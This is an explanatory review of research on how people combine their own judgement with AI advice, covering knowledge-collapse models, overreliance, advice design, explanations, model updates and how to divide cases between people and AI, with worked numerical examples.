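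There is some evidence of learning in colonoscopy too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on their own than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. The result does not contradict the Polish study, because beginners may learn from the AI's marks what an adenoma looks like, which experienced doctors already know.

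### A common stock of knowledge

Working something out can also help other people. A programmer who traces a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she posts the solution online, she saves others the trouble. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to such shared knowledge when AI gives people answers for their own cases.

In the model, a person has to estimate a general fact, such as how a disease works, and a fact about her own case, such as a patient's condition. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. Her effort, e, gives her evidence about the case and adds to the stock of general knowledge, X, which everybody can use in the next period. Her contribution to X is too small to benefit her, so she considers only her own case when she decides how hard to work. The AI gives her advice about the case, with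 precision τA, but no general knowledge.

The stock in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + ke) + s

where k measures how well the community pools what its members learn, and s measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. People make more effort when X is high, because evidence about a case is more useful to someone who understands the general picture. They make less effort when τA is high.

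For example, suppose that effort costs e²/2, k is 10 and s is 0.1. A person starts with evidence of precision 1 about her case, and each unit of effort adds another 1. She earns 1 if both estimates are within one unit of the truth, and nothing otherwise. The model then gives these long-run results:

| AI's precision, τA | Effort | General fact right | Own case right | Both right | Payoff after effort |
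|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.190 | 94% | 72% | 68% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 89% | 85% | 76% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 82% | 92% | 76% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 67% | 97% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 37% | Over 99% | 37% | 0.37 |

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a moderately accurate AI makes people better off, but a very accurate one leaves them worse off than they would be without AI, even though nobody misuses the advice. At any given stock of knowledge, each person gains from a better AI. The harm comes from the knowledge that earlier users did not pass on. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the long-run payoff falls steadily once the AI's precision passes a certain level, and eventually approaches zero.

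In this example, the stock would recover if the AI disappeared. Recovery depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for a little more of it falls by 1%. The elasticity is 1 in this example. If it is above 4, the stock has a threshold. Above the threshold, people learn enough to return the stock to a high level. Below it, they know too little for effort to be worthwhile, so they learn less and the stock declines towards zero. A more accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond some accuracy the stock declines from any starting point.

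At an elasticity of 4, which is high, halving the reward for extra effort would cut people's effort to one sixteenth. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that the predicted collapse depends on this number, which nobody has measured. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the elasticity to be lower in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum level of learning.

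### What would reverse the result

The model assumes that AI does not add to general knowledge. If AI also helps people pool what they know, the stock of general knowledge still vanishes in the long run as the AI becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. In the example, k would have to grow at least about 55-fold as the AI's precision rose from 0 to 8. AI may also fail to improve pooling. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that an AI that combines people's beliefs and updates too quickly cannot reliably improve what they learn, whereas systems trained on local or specialized data can.

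AI may also discover things itself. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it already does where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. A steady flow of such discoveries keeps the stock of shared knowledge above zero, though a more accurate AI still lowers it. The stock could rise instead if discoveries increased quickly enough with the AI's accuracy, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not model this case.

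The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge may matter even more. It fits an AI that describes a patient's condition and leaves the treatment to the doctor, but not one that names the right treatment. A doctor could follow that recommendation without understanding the disease, so she would lose much less as general knowledge declined.

The result also depends on people producing general knowledge as a by-product of learning about their own cases. If they contributed the same amount however hard they worked on those cases, the AI would not reduce the stock of general knowledge. Paying people to contribute would weaken the effect for a similar reason. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out overlapping generations, and that including them would change its conclusions about stability.

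The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the decline in activity to people asking AI instead. The decline does not show that programmers know less or write worse software.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest adding noise to AI recommendations to keep their accuracy at the most beneficial level, if necessary after a temporary ban to let the stock of shared knowledge recover. The critique argues that this is politically infeasible and that better pooling of verified human knowledge, which always raises welfare in the model, is preferable.

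### When colleagues stop checking

People also learn from each other how far to trust an AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this with 400 artificial users over 100 rounds. In each round, a user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. Users who check find out how good the answer was, while those who do not check get a weaker and overly favourable impression.

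Letting users learn from one another's experiences made their levels of trust more alike, but did not make them rely on the AI more overall. Checking nearly disappeared only when Biswas added a second influence, which made users more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they saw others doing so. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of decisions in which users checked fell from 29% to 0.2% as this influence grew. Each user who stopped checking made others more likely to stop, and the group learned less about the AI's mistakes.

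The decline was gradual, so a real organization might not notice it. At a moderate level of influence, users checked 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this to 12%, and weakening the influence raised it to 17%. Making other users' checks visible raised it to 100%, but only because Biswas assumed that seeing others check sways users more than three times as strongly as seeing them use the AI without checking.

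Biswas did not fit the simulation to data on real users, so these figures are not forecasts. The decline in checking also follows largely from the assumption that people copy colleagues who do not check. Researchers could test that assumption by varying what employees see of each other's checking and recording how often each employee checks.

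## How AI advice should be designed

A designer can try to improve AI advice by putting more new information into it, helping people give it the right weight, or getting them to keep looking for their own evidence. Each approach has drawbacks, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

### Training an AI on what people miss

Developers usually train an AI to predict a true value, such as the price of a house. Amin and colleagues suggest training it on what people miss, a method called residual learning. Developers need past cases that record both the person's unaided estimate and the true value, and they train the model to predict the difference between the two. If estate agents judge kitchens well but never check roofs, their errors will depend on the roof and not the kitchen, so the model learns about roofs.

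The AI might then tell an agent that houses like this one usually sell for $20,000 more than agents expect. She can add the $20,000 to her own estimate without working out how much of the AI's evidence she already had, because the training has already removed that overlap. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that an AI focused on what people overlook would be "conditionally independent by design". People would then be right to treat it as an independent source.

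In the cue model, a less accurate AI can help more. As before, the agent has 50 cues, and her expected loss when she decides alone is 0.5. One AI is a general model with 50 cues, 35 of which she already has, so it adds 15. Another has 40 cues, 8 of which she already has, so it adds 32.

| AI | Cues shared / new | Loss of AI alone | Lowest possible loss with advice | Loss of an agent who double counts |
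|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 35 / 15 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| Complementary model | 8 / 32 | 0.556 | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| General model without the shared cues | 0 / 15 | 0.769 | 0.435 | 0.435 |

The general model would do better on a benchmark test, since the complementary model's typical error is about 5% larger. But the complementary model reduces the agent's loss by 0.102, about nine times as much as the general model does, because it gives her more new information and less to count twice. Even deleting the 35 shared cues from the general model would make it nearly six times as useful to her, though far worse on its own. Similarly, Kong and colleagues prove that in yes-or-no decisions, reducing overlap makes a person who neglects it more accurate, even when the AI's own accuracy stays the same.

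The disadvantage of tailoring an AI to what one person knows is that it suits only people with the same knowledge. A novice with no evidence of their own would do best with the general model. An AI that leaves out familiar evidence also can't catch an expert's slips, such as when a tired radiologist overlooks an obvious patch. The training data can also go out of date. If agents start checking roofs themselves, the AI's correction for roofs will count that evidence a second time. Developers will then need new records of unaided judgements, which are harder to collect once everyone uses the AI.

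Another approach is to train the AI to minimize errors in the person's final decisions. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) does this with a model of how the person combines the AI's recommendation with her own judgement. Mistakes in the AI's advice then matter only if they change her decision. The paper also describes a trade-off between complementing people and agreeing with them. An AI that specializes in a doctor's weak areas may make mistakes in her strong ones, where she will notice them, and she may then ignore its advice when she needs it.

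Some experimental evidence supports designing advice around people's mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran a simulated hiring task in which each person made 25 decisions. According to Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*, people decided most accurately with an algorithm that made recommendations where they were likely to be unsure or wrong, and less accurately with an algorithm built purely for prediction or with no algorithm. Part of the benefit may have come from choosing which cases received advice.

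### Showing which evidence is new

People can also use an ordinary AI better if they know what it has taken into account. Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 bottles of sunscreen, without accounting for a festival that will add 40 sales. The manager knows about the festival but overestimates ordinary sales by 10, so she forecasts 150. If the algorithm is right about ordinary sales, the best forecast is 140, but averaging the two forecasts gives 125. For another product, the algorithm forecasts 100 and the manager forecasts 110, but she knows nothing relevant that the algorithm missed. She should accept 100, but averaging gives 105. Averaging therefore gives the algorithm too much weight for the sunscreen and too little for the other product.

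*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this habit naïve advice weighting. In an experiment where people forecast demand for 20 products, the habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, people saw which features the algorithm used, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to depart from the algorithm's forecast only to account for information the algorithm lacked, and error fell by 34%.

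*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that designers ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know, instead of asking for a full forecast. The manager would answer "40 more", and her mistake about ordinary sales would not enter the calculation. The paper proves that when human judgement contains random error, asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions.

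The manager still has to know what information the algorithm used. If its forecast of 140 already accounts for the festival and she doesn't know this, she will count the festival twice and raise the forecast to 180. A list of inputs prevents this mistake for a simple forecasting algorithm, but nobody can write such a list for a chatbot. A chatbot could at least mark the statements that only repeat what the user typed.

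Breaking advice into parts does not always help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested advice that gave a separate recommendation for each kind of input instead of one combined recommendation. With the separate recommendations, people were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong.

### Probabilities and track records

An AI that is right 80% of the time may be right in nearly all easy cases and half of the hard ones. Showing a probability for each case lets people rely on the AI more where it is more likely to be right. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the patients given an 80% probability of illness are ill.

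Chatbots can also express uncertainty in words. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. But it is hard to tell when a chatbot should use them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers still can't reliably compute how uncertain a language model's answer is, and that current models tend to sound confident by default. If a chatbot hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, people will follow it less without becoming better at spotting its mistakes.

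Even good probabilities may not be enough to improve decisions. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw a probability for every condition, and intermediate probabilities still made their decisions worse.

Seeing an AI's track record could help people who can't check its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how good an adviser is over repeated conversations. Participants learned this only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

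The most useful record shows how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the user. In our earlier example, the AI was right in 32 of its 44 disagreements with the radiologist, or 73%. Telling her this would help her more in deciding what to do than telling her that the AI is 80% accurate. Separate figures for sharp and blurred images would be better still, since she should follow the AI on the sharp ones and trust herself on the blurred ones.

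A hospital that shows a radiologist the AI's track record should also show her own. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find that people give AI too little weight mainly because they overestimate their own evidence, and less because they underestimate the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is would not correct that mistake. But hospitals can't keep accurate track records for the many X-rays where nobody finds out whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

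### Warnings about shared evidence

The display could show when a person and an AI have used the same evidence. Amine Bennouna, who worked on the overlap models, compares the problem to an echo chamber, as quoted in Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026). The article suggests warning users when their reasoning overlaps heavily with the AI's, and encouraging them to use the advice more when it does not. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, adds that if a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is correct, the screen could show the AI's uncertainty and suggest other sources of information.

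Laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect warnings to work. Most people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment could do the arithmetic needed to avoid double counting but did not notice that they had to. However, Kong and colleagues did not test warnings on users.

A radiologist could not tell from a general warning such as "the AI has seen the same X-ray" how far to move her estimate, or even in which direction. In the earlier example, she puts the probability of illness at 50% and the AI shows 30%. She may raise her estimate because 30% is above the base rate of 10%. The display could add that the AI usually gives 60% for images that look this suspicious to her, which would make it clear that 30% is reassuring. The software would need to record her estimate before showing the AI's, and have enough of her past cases for comparison.

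Encouraging people to follow the AI whenever overlap is low is also risky. According to Infobae, participants in the study by Kong and colleagues knew fewer physics equations than the AI but more about moral norms. Overlap was low in both subjects. A message based only on overlap would encourage people to follow the AI on moral questions, where their own knowledge may be better. The message would also have to depend on the AI's ability.

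The overlap is also hard to measure, as the conflicting estimates for GPT-4o show. A designer who used the wrong estimate could warn users when they needed encouragement.

### Why correcting one bias can backfire

Distrust can offset double counting, so removing the distrust can leave people worse off. For example, if the estate agent has a very weak AI and an overlap of 0.6, double counting makes her move her estimate 2.5 times as far towards the AI's as she should. If she also distrusts the AI and moves only 40% as far as she otherwise would, the two mistakes cancel exactly, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

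| Double counts? | Distrusts the AI? | Movement compared with the best | Net effect, as a share of the advice's marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | +100% |
| Yes | No | 2.5 | −125% |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | +64% |
| No | No | 1 | +100% |

If a campaign removes only the decision maker's distrust, the advice harms her instead of helping. If a warning stops only the double counting, she loses about a third of the advice's benefit. Removing both leaves her with the same benefit as at the start, but she would then cope better with a different AI.

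Few people's mistakes will cancel out so neatly, but a designer can't tell which bias to correct by looking at only one. Testing how each change affects the accuracy of final decisions is safer. Kong and colleagues recommend raising trust only where the AI is strong. Infobae reports that adjusting trust raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points in a test with participants, but this figure comes from the simulated decision rule, which no participant used.

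### Making people think first

Some designs make advice less convenient so that people keep thinking for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these, called cognitive forcing designs, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait for its recommendation, or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

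Their dislike may be reasonable. Our recruiter stopped phoning universities when the AI's tips were right 85% of the time. If her employer required her to phone before seeing each tip, her accuracy would rise from 85% to 98.5%, but her payoff after subtracting effort would fall from 8.50 to 8.05. The requirement would be worthwhile only if a correct decision were worth more than about 13.3 to her employer, compared with 10 to her.

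Requiring a recruiter to enter a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also does not ensure careful thought, because the recruiter can guess. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing methods like this one helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people who enjoy such thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so these methods may be least effective for the people who most need them.

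Later work, such as Guo, Wu and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment, suggests that asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice makes them follow it less, without making them better at judging it. The ChatBench workers also answered first, and they followed GPT-4o too rarely. Answering first helps most when people would otherwise accept bad advice, and it can do harm when the AI is usually right.

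Giving advice only on request has not prevented over-reliance either. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to consult the chatbot and still usually followed its wrong advice. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, having to ask made no difference. Paying participants for accuracy made them ask less often, but designers usually cannot control what users gain from being right.

An AI can also ask a question instead of giving an answer. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), people judged whether arguments were logically sound. They did better when the AI presented its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong. Questions suit tasks like this one, where people already have what they need to work out the answer. A question would not help someone who has forgotten a fact they need, such as the colour of a uniform in a film.

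### Evidence without a verdict

Another way to keep people involved is to show them evidence and let them draw the conclusion. Warren and colleagues describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system lists the evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them. A doctor might see which findings support pneumonia and which support cancer. She then has to weigh the findings herself, which takes longer than reading a recommendation and makes no use of any information the AI has about how to weigh them.

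A fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues shows how people use evidence when it is easy to reach, though it did not test this design. In it, 208 online workers saw eight claims each, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen. They decided whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They most often named the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether it was certain.

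In their pilot study, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true and gave them unlimited time. Some participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI. With enough time and readable evidence, many people may not need an AI's verdict, but an employer who bought an AI to save time will probably not give them that long.

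Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which providing sources reduced over-reliance on a chatbot, although participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experiment's researchers had checked that the sources were good. If participants were responding to seeing links rather than reading the sources, a chatbot with bad sources might seem just as credible.

People are also more likely to check evidence when they distrust the AI. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A design that raises trust could therefore reduce checking, even if the evidence is one click away.

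### When explanations help

Explaining an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, the experiment with law school admission questions mentioned earlier. The explanations did not improve people's results, although many designers had expected them to help people spot the AI's mistakes.

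Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people read an explanation critically when it is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. An explanation could reduce over-reliance if it made checking the AI's route much easier than solving a difficult maze.

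The recruiter's phone calls show how both results can be true. When the AI's tips are right 85% of the time, a call is worth 1.35 to her and costs 1.8, so she does not make it. If the AI's explanation links to the university's register, she can get the same information at a cost of 0.5. She will check, which raises her accuracy to 98.5% and her payoff from 8.50 to 9.35. But if the explanation is just a persuasive paragraph that convinces her the tip is 95% certain, she will think a check is worth only 0.45, and she may not check even at a cost of 0.5.

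Recent studies mostly fit this account, since many of the explanations they tested gave people little to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding natural-language explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but there was no evidence that they helped people spot wrong advice.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups to make more mistakes, whether the suggestions came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. With a bare label, the over-reliance rate was 66% for tutors and 75.5% for the others. With written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly, so experience did not clearly protect tutors from wrong suggestions that came with plausible reasoning.

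Experience with AI may matter too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time if they had no experience with AI, and 36.9% of the time if they did. The experienced group switched to right suggestions 51.1% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced group more than text did, with 59% switching to wrong suggestions. These figures are descriptive and were not tested statistically, so they are a weak basis for choosing a format.

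Longer conversations let people question the AI's reasoning, but this seems to help them defend what they already know more than it helps them discover the right answer. In the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people could talk to the adviser and were already confident of the right answer. When people were unsure or saw only fixed hints, false claims were just as persuasive as true ones.

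Explanations may also work better when people learn whether the advice was right. *Max-Planck-Institut*, an article on the German site wissen.de, describes a reanalysis of 74 studies by Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues. In studies with both explanations and feedback, people working with AI tended to outperform whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none varied it within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

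Even explanations that people like can lead them to check the evidence less. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who saw a written explanation used the original documents less, although they still consulted them when the explanation seemed flawed. A designer could reduce this problem by having the explanation point to the specific sentence or part of an image that would settle the question.

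### When an update moves the errors

People who work with an AI for long enough may learn where it fails, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed that a more accurate version can reduce the joint performance of the person and the AI if it makes mistakes in cases where the old version was reliable.

Suppose 25 of the 100 scans in the radiologist example are blurred, and she is right about 19 of those on her own. She has learned to trust herself on blurred scans and the AI on sharp ones. The table shows what happens if she keeps doing this after an update to the AI.

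| Version | AI right on 25 blurred scans | AI right on 75 sharp scans | AI alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 68 | 80 | 87 |
| More accurate update | 24 | 60 | 84 | 79 |
| Compatible update | 12 | 70 | 82 | 89 |

The more accurate update raises the AI's score by 4 but lowers hers by 8. She now rejects its good advice on blurred scans and accepts more bad advice on sharp ones. If she notices the change and starts following the AI on every scan, she will get 84 right, still fewer than before the update. She used to be able to tell from the blurring when to overrule the AI, and unless she finds a new clue, she can't do better than the AI alone.

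The compatible update is less accurate but improves her results immediately, because it fixes old errors without adding new ones. Bansal and colleagues propose training updates with an extra penalty for mistakes in cases the previous version got right. The penalty can reduce accuracy, and it is useful only if users have learned something about the previous version that is worth preserving. A hospital with many new staff, or one that lets the AI decide alone, would be better off with the most accurate version.

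A developer who releases an incompatible update should tell users which kinds of cases have changed and start a new track record. If a radiologist still sees the old version's record, it will seem to support habits that no longer work. Without feedback on her diagnoses, she may have no other way to learn that those habits need to change.

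## When to give advice, withhold it or let the AI decide

However good an AI's advice is, an organisation still has to decide which cases a person should handle with the advice, which they should handle without it, and which the AI should decide.

### The average record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but there was no complementarity, because they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

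The second comparison varies a lot between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of person and AI alone |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |

In two experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. It may also matter that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. If they give advice too little weight, they lose little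 accuracy when the AI is worse than they are and a lot when it is better.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and only about a tenth of the results concern creating content. As AI systems improve, they will probably outperform people on more decisions, and in the experiments, adding a person to such decisions lowered performance. The results vary too much for a hospital to use the average to predict how its own doctors would perform with its own AI. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

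*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) builds on this meta-analysis and argues that experiments have given people too little chance to learn how to work with an AI. Few of the studies gave participants feedback, so the average may understate what experienced users can do.

Almost none of the experiments divided the work in advance. Three gave some parts of a task to people and others to the AI. Their results were slightly positive (g = 0.22), but this could easily be due to chance.

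### Choosing case by case

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) proposes dividing cases according to the AI's confidence. The method applies to yes-or-no questions and needs an AI with calibrated probabilities. When such an AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of x, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

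The researchers then show people the AI's probabilities and record V(x), which is how often people are right when the AI's probability is x. The AI should decide where V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy, and the person should decide elsewhere. V is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that the designer needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour, because their biases, effort and private evidence matter only through their effect on V.

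Suppose a hospital's AI sorts 1,000 scans into three bands:

| AI's probability of illness | Scans | AI alone is right | Radiologist with advice is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 455 | AI |
| 40% | 300 | 180 | 210 | Radiologist |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 148 | Radiologist |

The AI alone gets 795 scans right, and the radiologist with advice on every scan gets 813 right. Dividing the scans as in the last column gets 475 + 210 + 148 = 833 right.

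The hospital must also decide whether to show her the AI's probabilities for the 500 scans she reads. If it does not, she knows only that about 52% of those patients are ill, the average for the two bands. The method predicts that she will be right as often as people who see a probability of 52%. If that is 70% of the time, she will get 350 right, compared with 358 if she sees the exact probabilities. The advice therefore adds only 8 correct decisions when the AI handles the clear cases.

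Showing exact probabilities is best when the graph of V bends upwards, as it does here. If people stopped trying whenever the AI seemed fairly sure, the graph could bend downwards in places, and vaguer advice might then lead to better decisions.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on people who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They estimated V with 1,501 participants, predicted which arrangements would do best, and tried these on 2,000 others. Participants earned more for accurate answers. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not.

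People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside this range they would have done better by following it. The second group's results were:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person decides without advice | 68.9% |
| Person decides with advice | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest without advice | 74.7% |
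| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest with advice | 74.9% |

The last two results do not differ significantly (p = 0.44), so advice added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about. Better use of the advice could not have added much either, since a statistical model that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached only 75.3%. But if people have to make every decision, advice adds about 3.5 percentage points. Most of that gain does not require precise probabilities, since people who saw only one of three values did just as well (72.5%).

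People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. This made their own evidence only slightly worse, so hiding confident predictions to make people work harder was not worthwhile. Overrating their own evidence reduced their accuracy much more. The researchers estimate that correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting people's underweighting of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

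The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.25 and their own slightly less than 1, where 1 is full weight. In the same kind of updating model, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Both groups relied on themselves too much relative to the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest, but did not test, that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

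The same estimates of V can be used to forecast results with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it had web access. The best division of cases between people and Sol would give people 13.9%, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy to only 86.7%. If people decided every case with Sol's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%. Nobody has tested these arrangements on people, and the forecast assumes they would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

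### When the person and the AI share evidence

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the advice conveys. So a message that means "50%" should have the same effect whether the AI is unsure about every case or is sure about each one and reveals only the average.

This fails when people share the AI's evidence. In an extreme case, a radiologist gets exactly the same information from each scan as the AI. If the AI gives a 50% chance of illness because the scan is ambiguous, the scan is ambiguous to her too, and she will be right half the time. If the AI instead gives 50% to every patient in a batch because half are obviously ill and half are obviously healthy, she can tell them apart and will be right every time.

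In our example, the scans that the AI puts at 5% might also look healthy to the radiologist. The average probability across all 1,000 scans is 28.5%. Suppose people who see that figure are right 74% of the time. The method then predicts that she would get 740 scans right without advice, and that advice on every scan would add 73. But if she is right on 90% of the easy scans and 70% of the others without advice, she would get 800 right, and advice would add only 13.

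The fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little with the AI's. The correlation between their unaided judgements and its probabilities was 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. Even so, the method slightly underestimated their accuracy without advice, predicting 67.3% when it was 68.9%, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The error could be much larger when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray.

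A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring how well radiologists do without advice instead of predicting it. The choice between automation and full advice is safer because it relies mainly on the accuracy people achieved when they saw the exact probabilities.

### Learning to defer

Another approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to assign each case to either the person or the AI. The person does not see the AI's predictions. The system learns from records of the person's decisions, the AI's predictions and the true outcomes, and it can use any feature of a case, not just the AI's confidence.

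In the blurring example, the radiologist was right on 19 of the 25 blurred scans and the AI on 68 of the 75 sharp ones. A system that sends her the blurred scans and gives the AI the rest gets 87 of the 100 right. She would get the same number right with advice if she knew exactly when to overrule it, but under this system she does not have to know that blurring matters. She also cannot double-count evidence she shares with the AI, because she never sees its advice.

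This approach usually assumes that people will decide a case the same way regardless of which other cases they get. A radiologist who knows that she receives only doubtful scans may read them differently. Records of unaided decisions are also a poor guide to how people will respond to advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate that such records would predict 61% accuracy on the statements the AI rated as probably false, but people who saw the average probability for those statements were right 73% of the time.

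A hospital that gives some scans to the AI also stops learning how well its radiologists would read them, and the radiologists lose practice on those scans. The hospital could still send the radiologists a small random share of the AI's scans, which would lower accuracy slightly but show whether the division of work was still right.

### Why two good forecasts can combine badly

An organisation without such records might try a simple rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whoever is more confident. But these rules can do worse than either the person or the AI alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a radiologist and an AI assess 150 patients:

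| Radiologist's probability | AI's probability | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 10 |

Each of them gives a 90% chance of illness to 100 patients, of whom 90 are ill, and a 20% chance to 50 patients, of whom 10 are ill. Both are therefore calibrated, and each classifies 130 patients correctly alone. They disagree about 20 patients, all of whom are healthy. The average for these patients is 55%, so the averaging rule labels them all ill and gets only 120 patients right in total. Following the more confident of the two gives the same result, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. Someone who had seen the table would call these 20 patients healthy and get 140 right.

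Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. If a fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer never does worse than the least accurate forecaster in any situation, it must always follow the same forecaster, except when another one is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a forecaster who is right in 95% of such cases overall may still be wrong in most of the cases where the other forecaster disagrees.

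The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that simple rules usually fail. It also does not apply if the organisation knows that the two forecasters' errors are independent, or has records of both forecasts and the outcome for the same cases. Learning to defer uses such records, and V summarises them.

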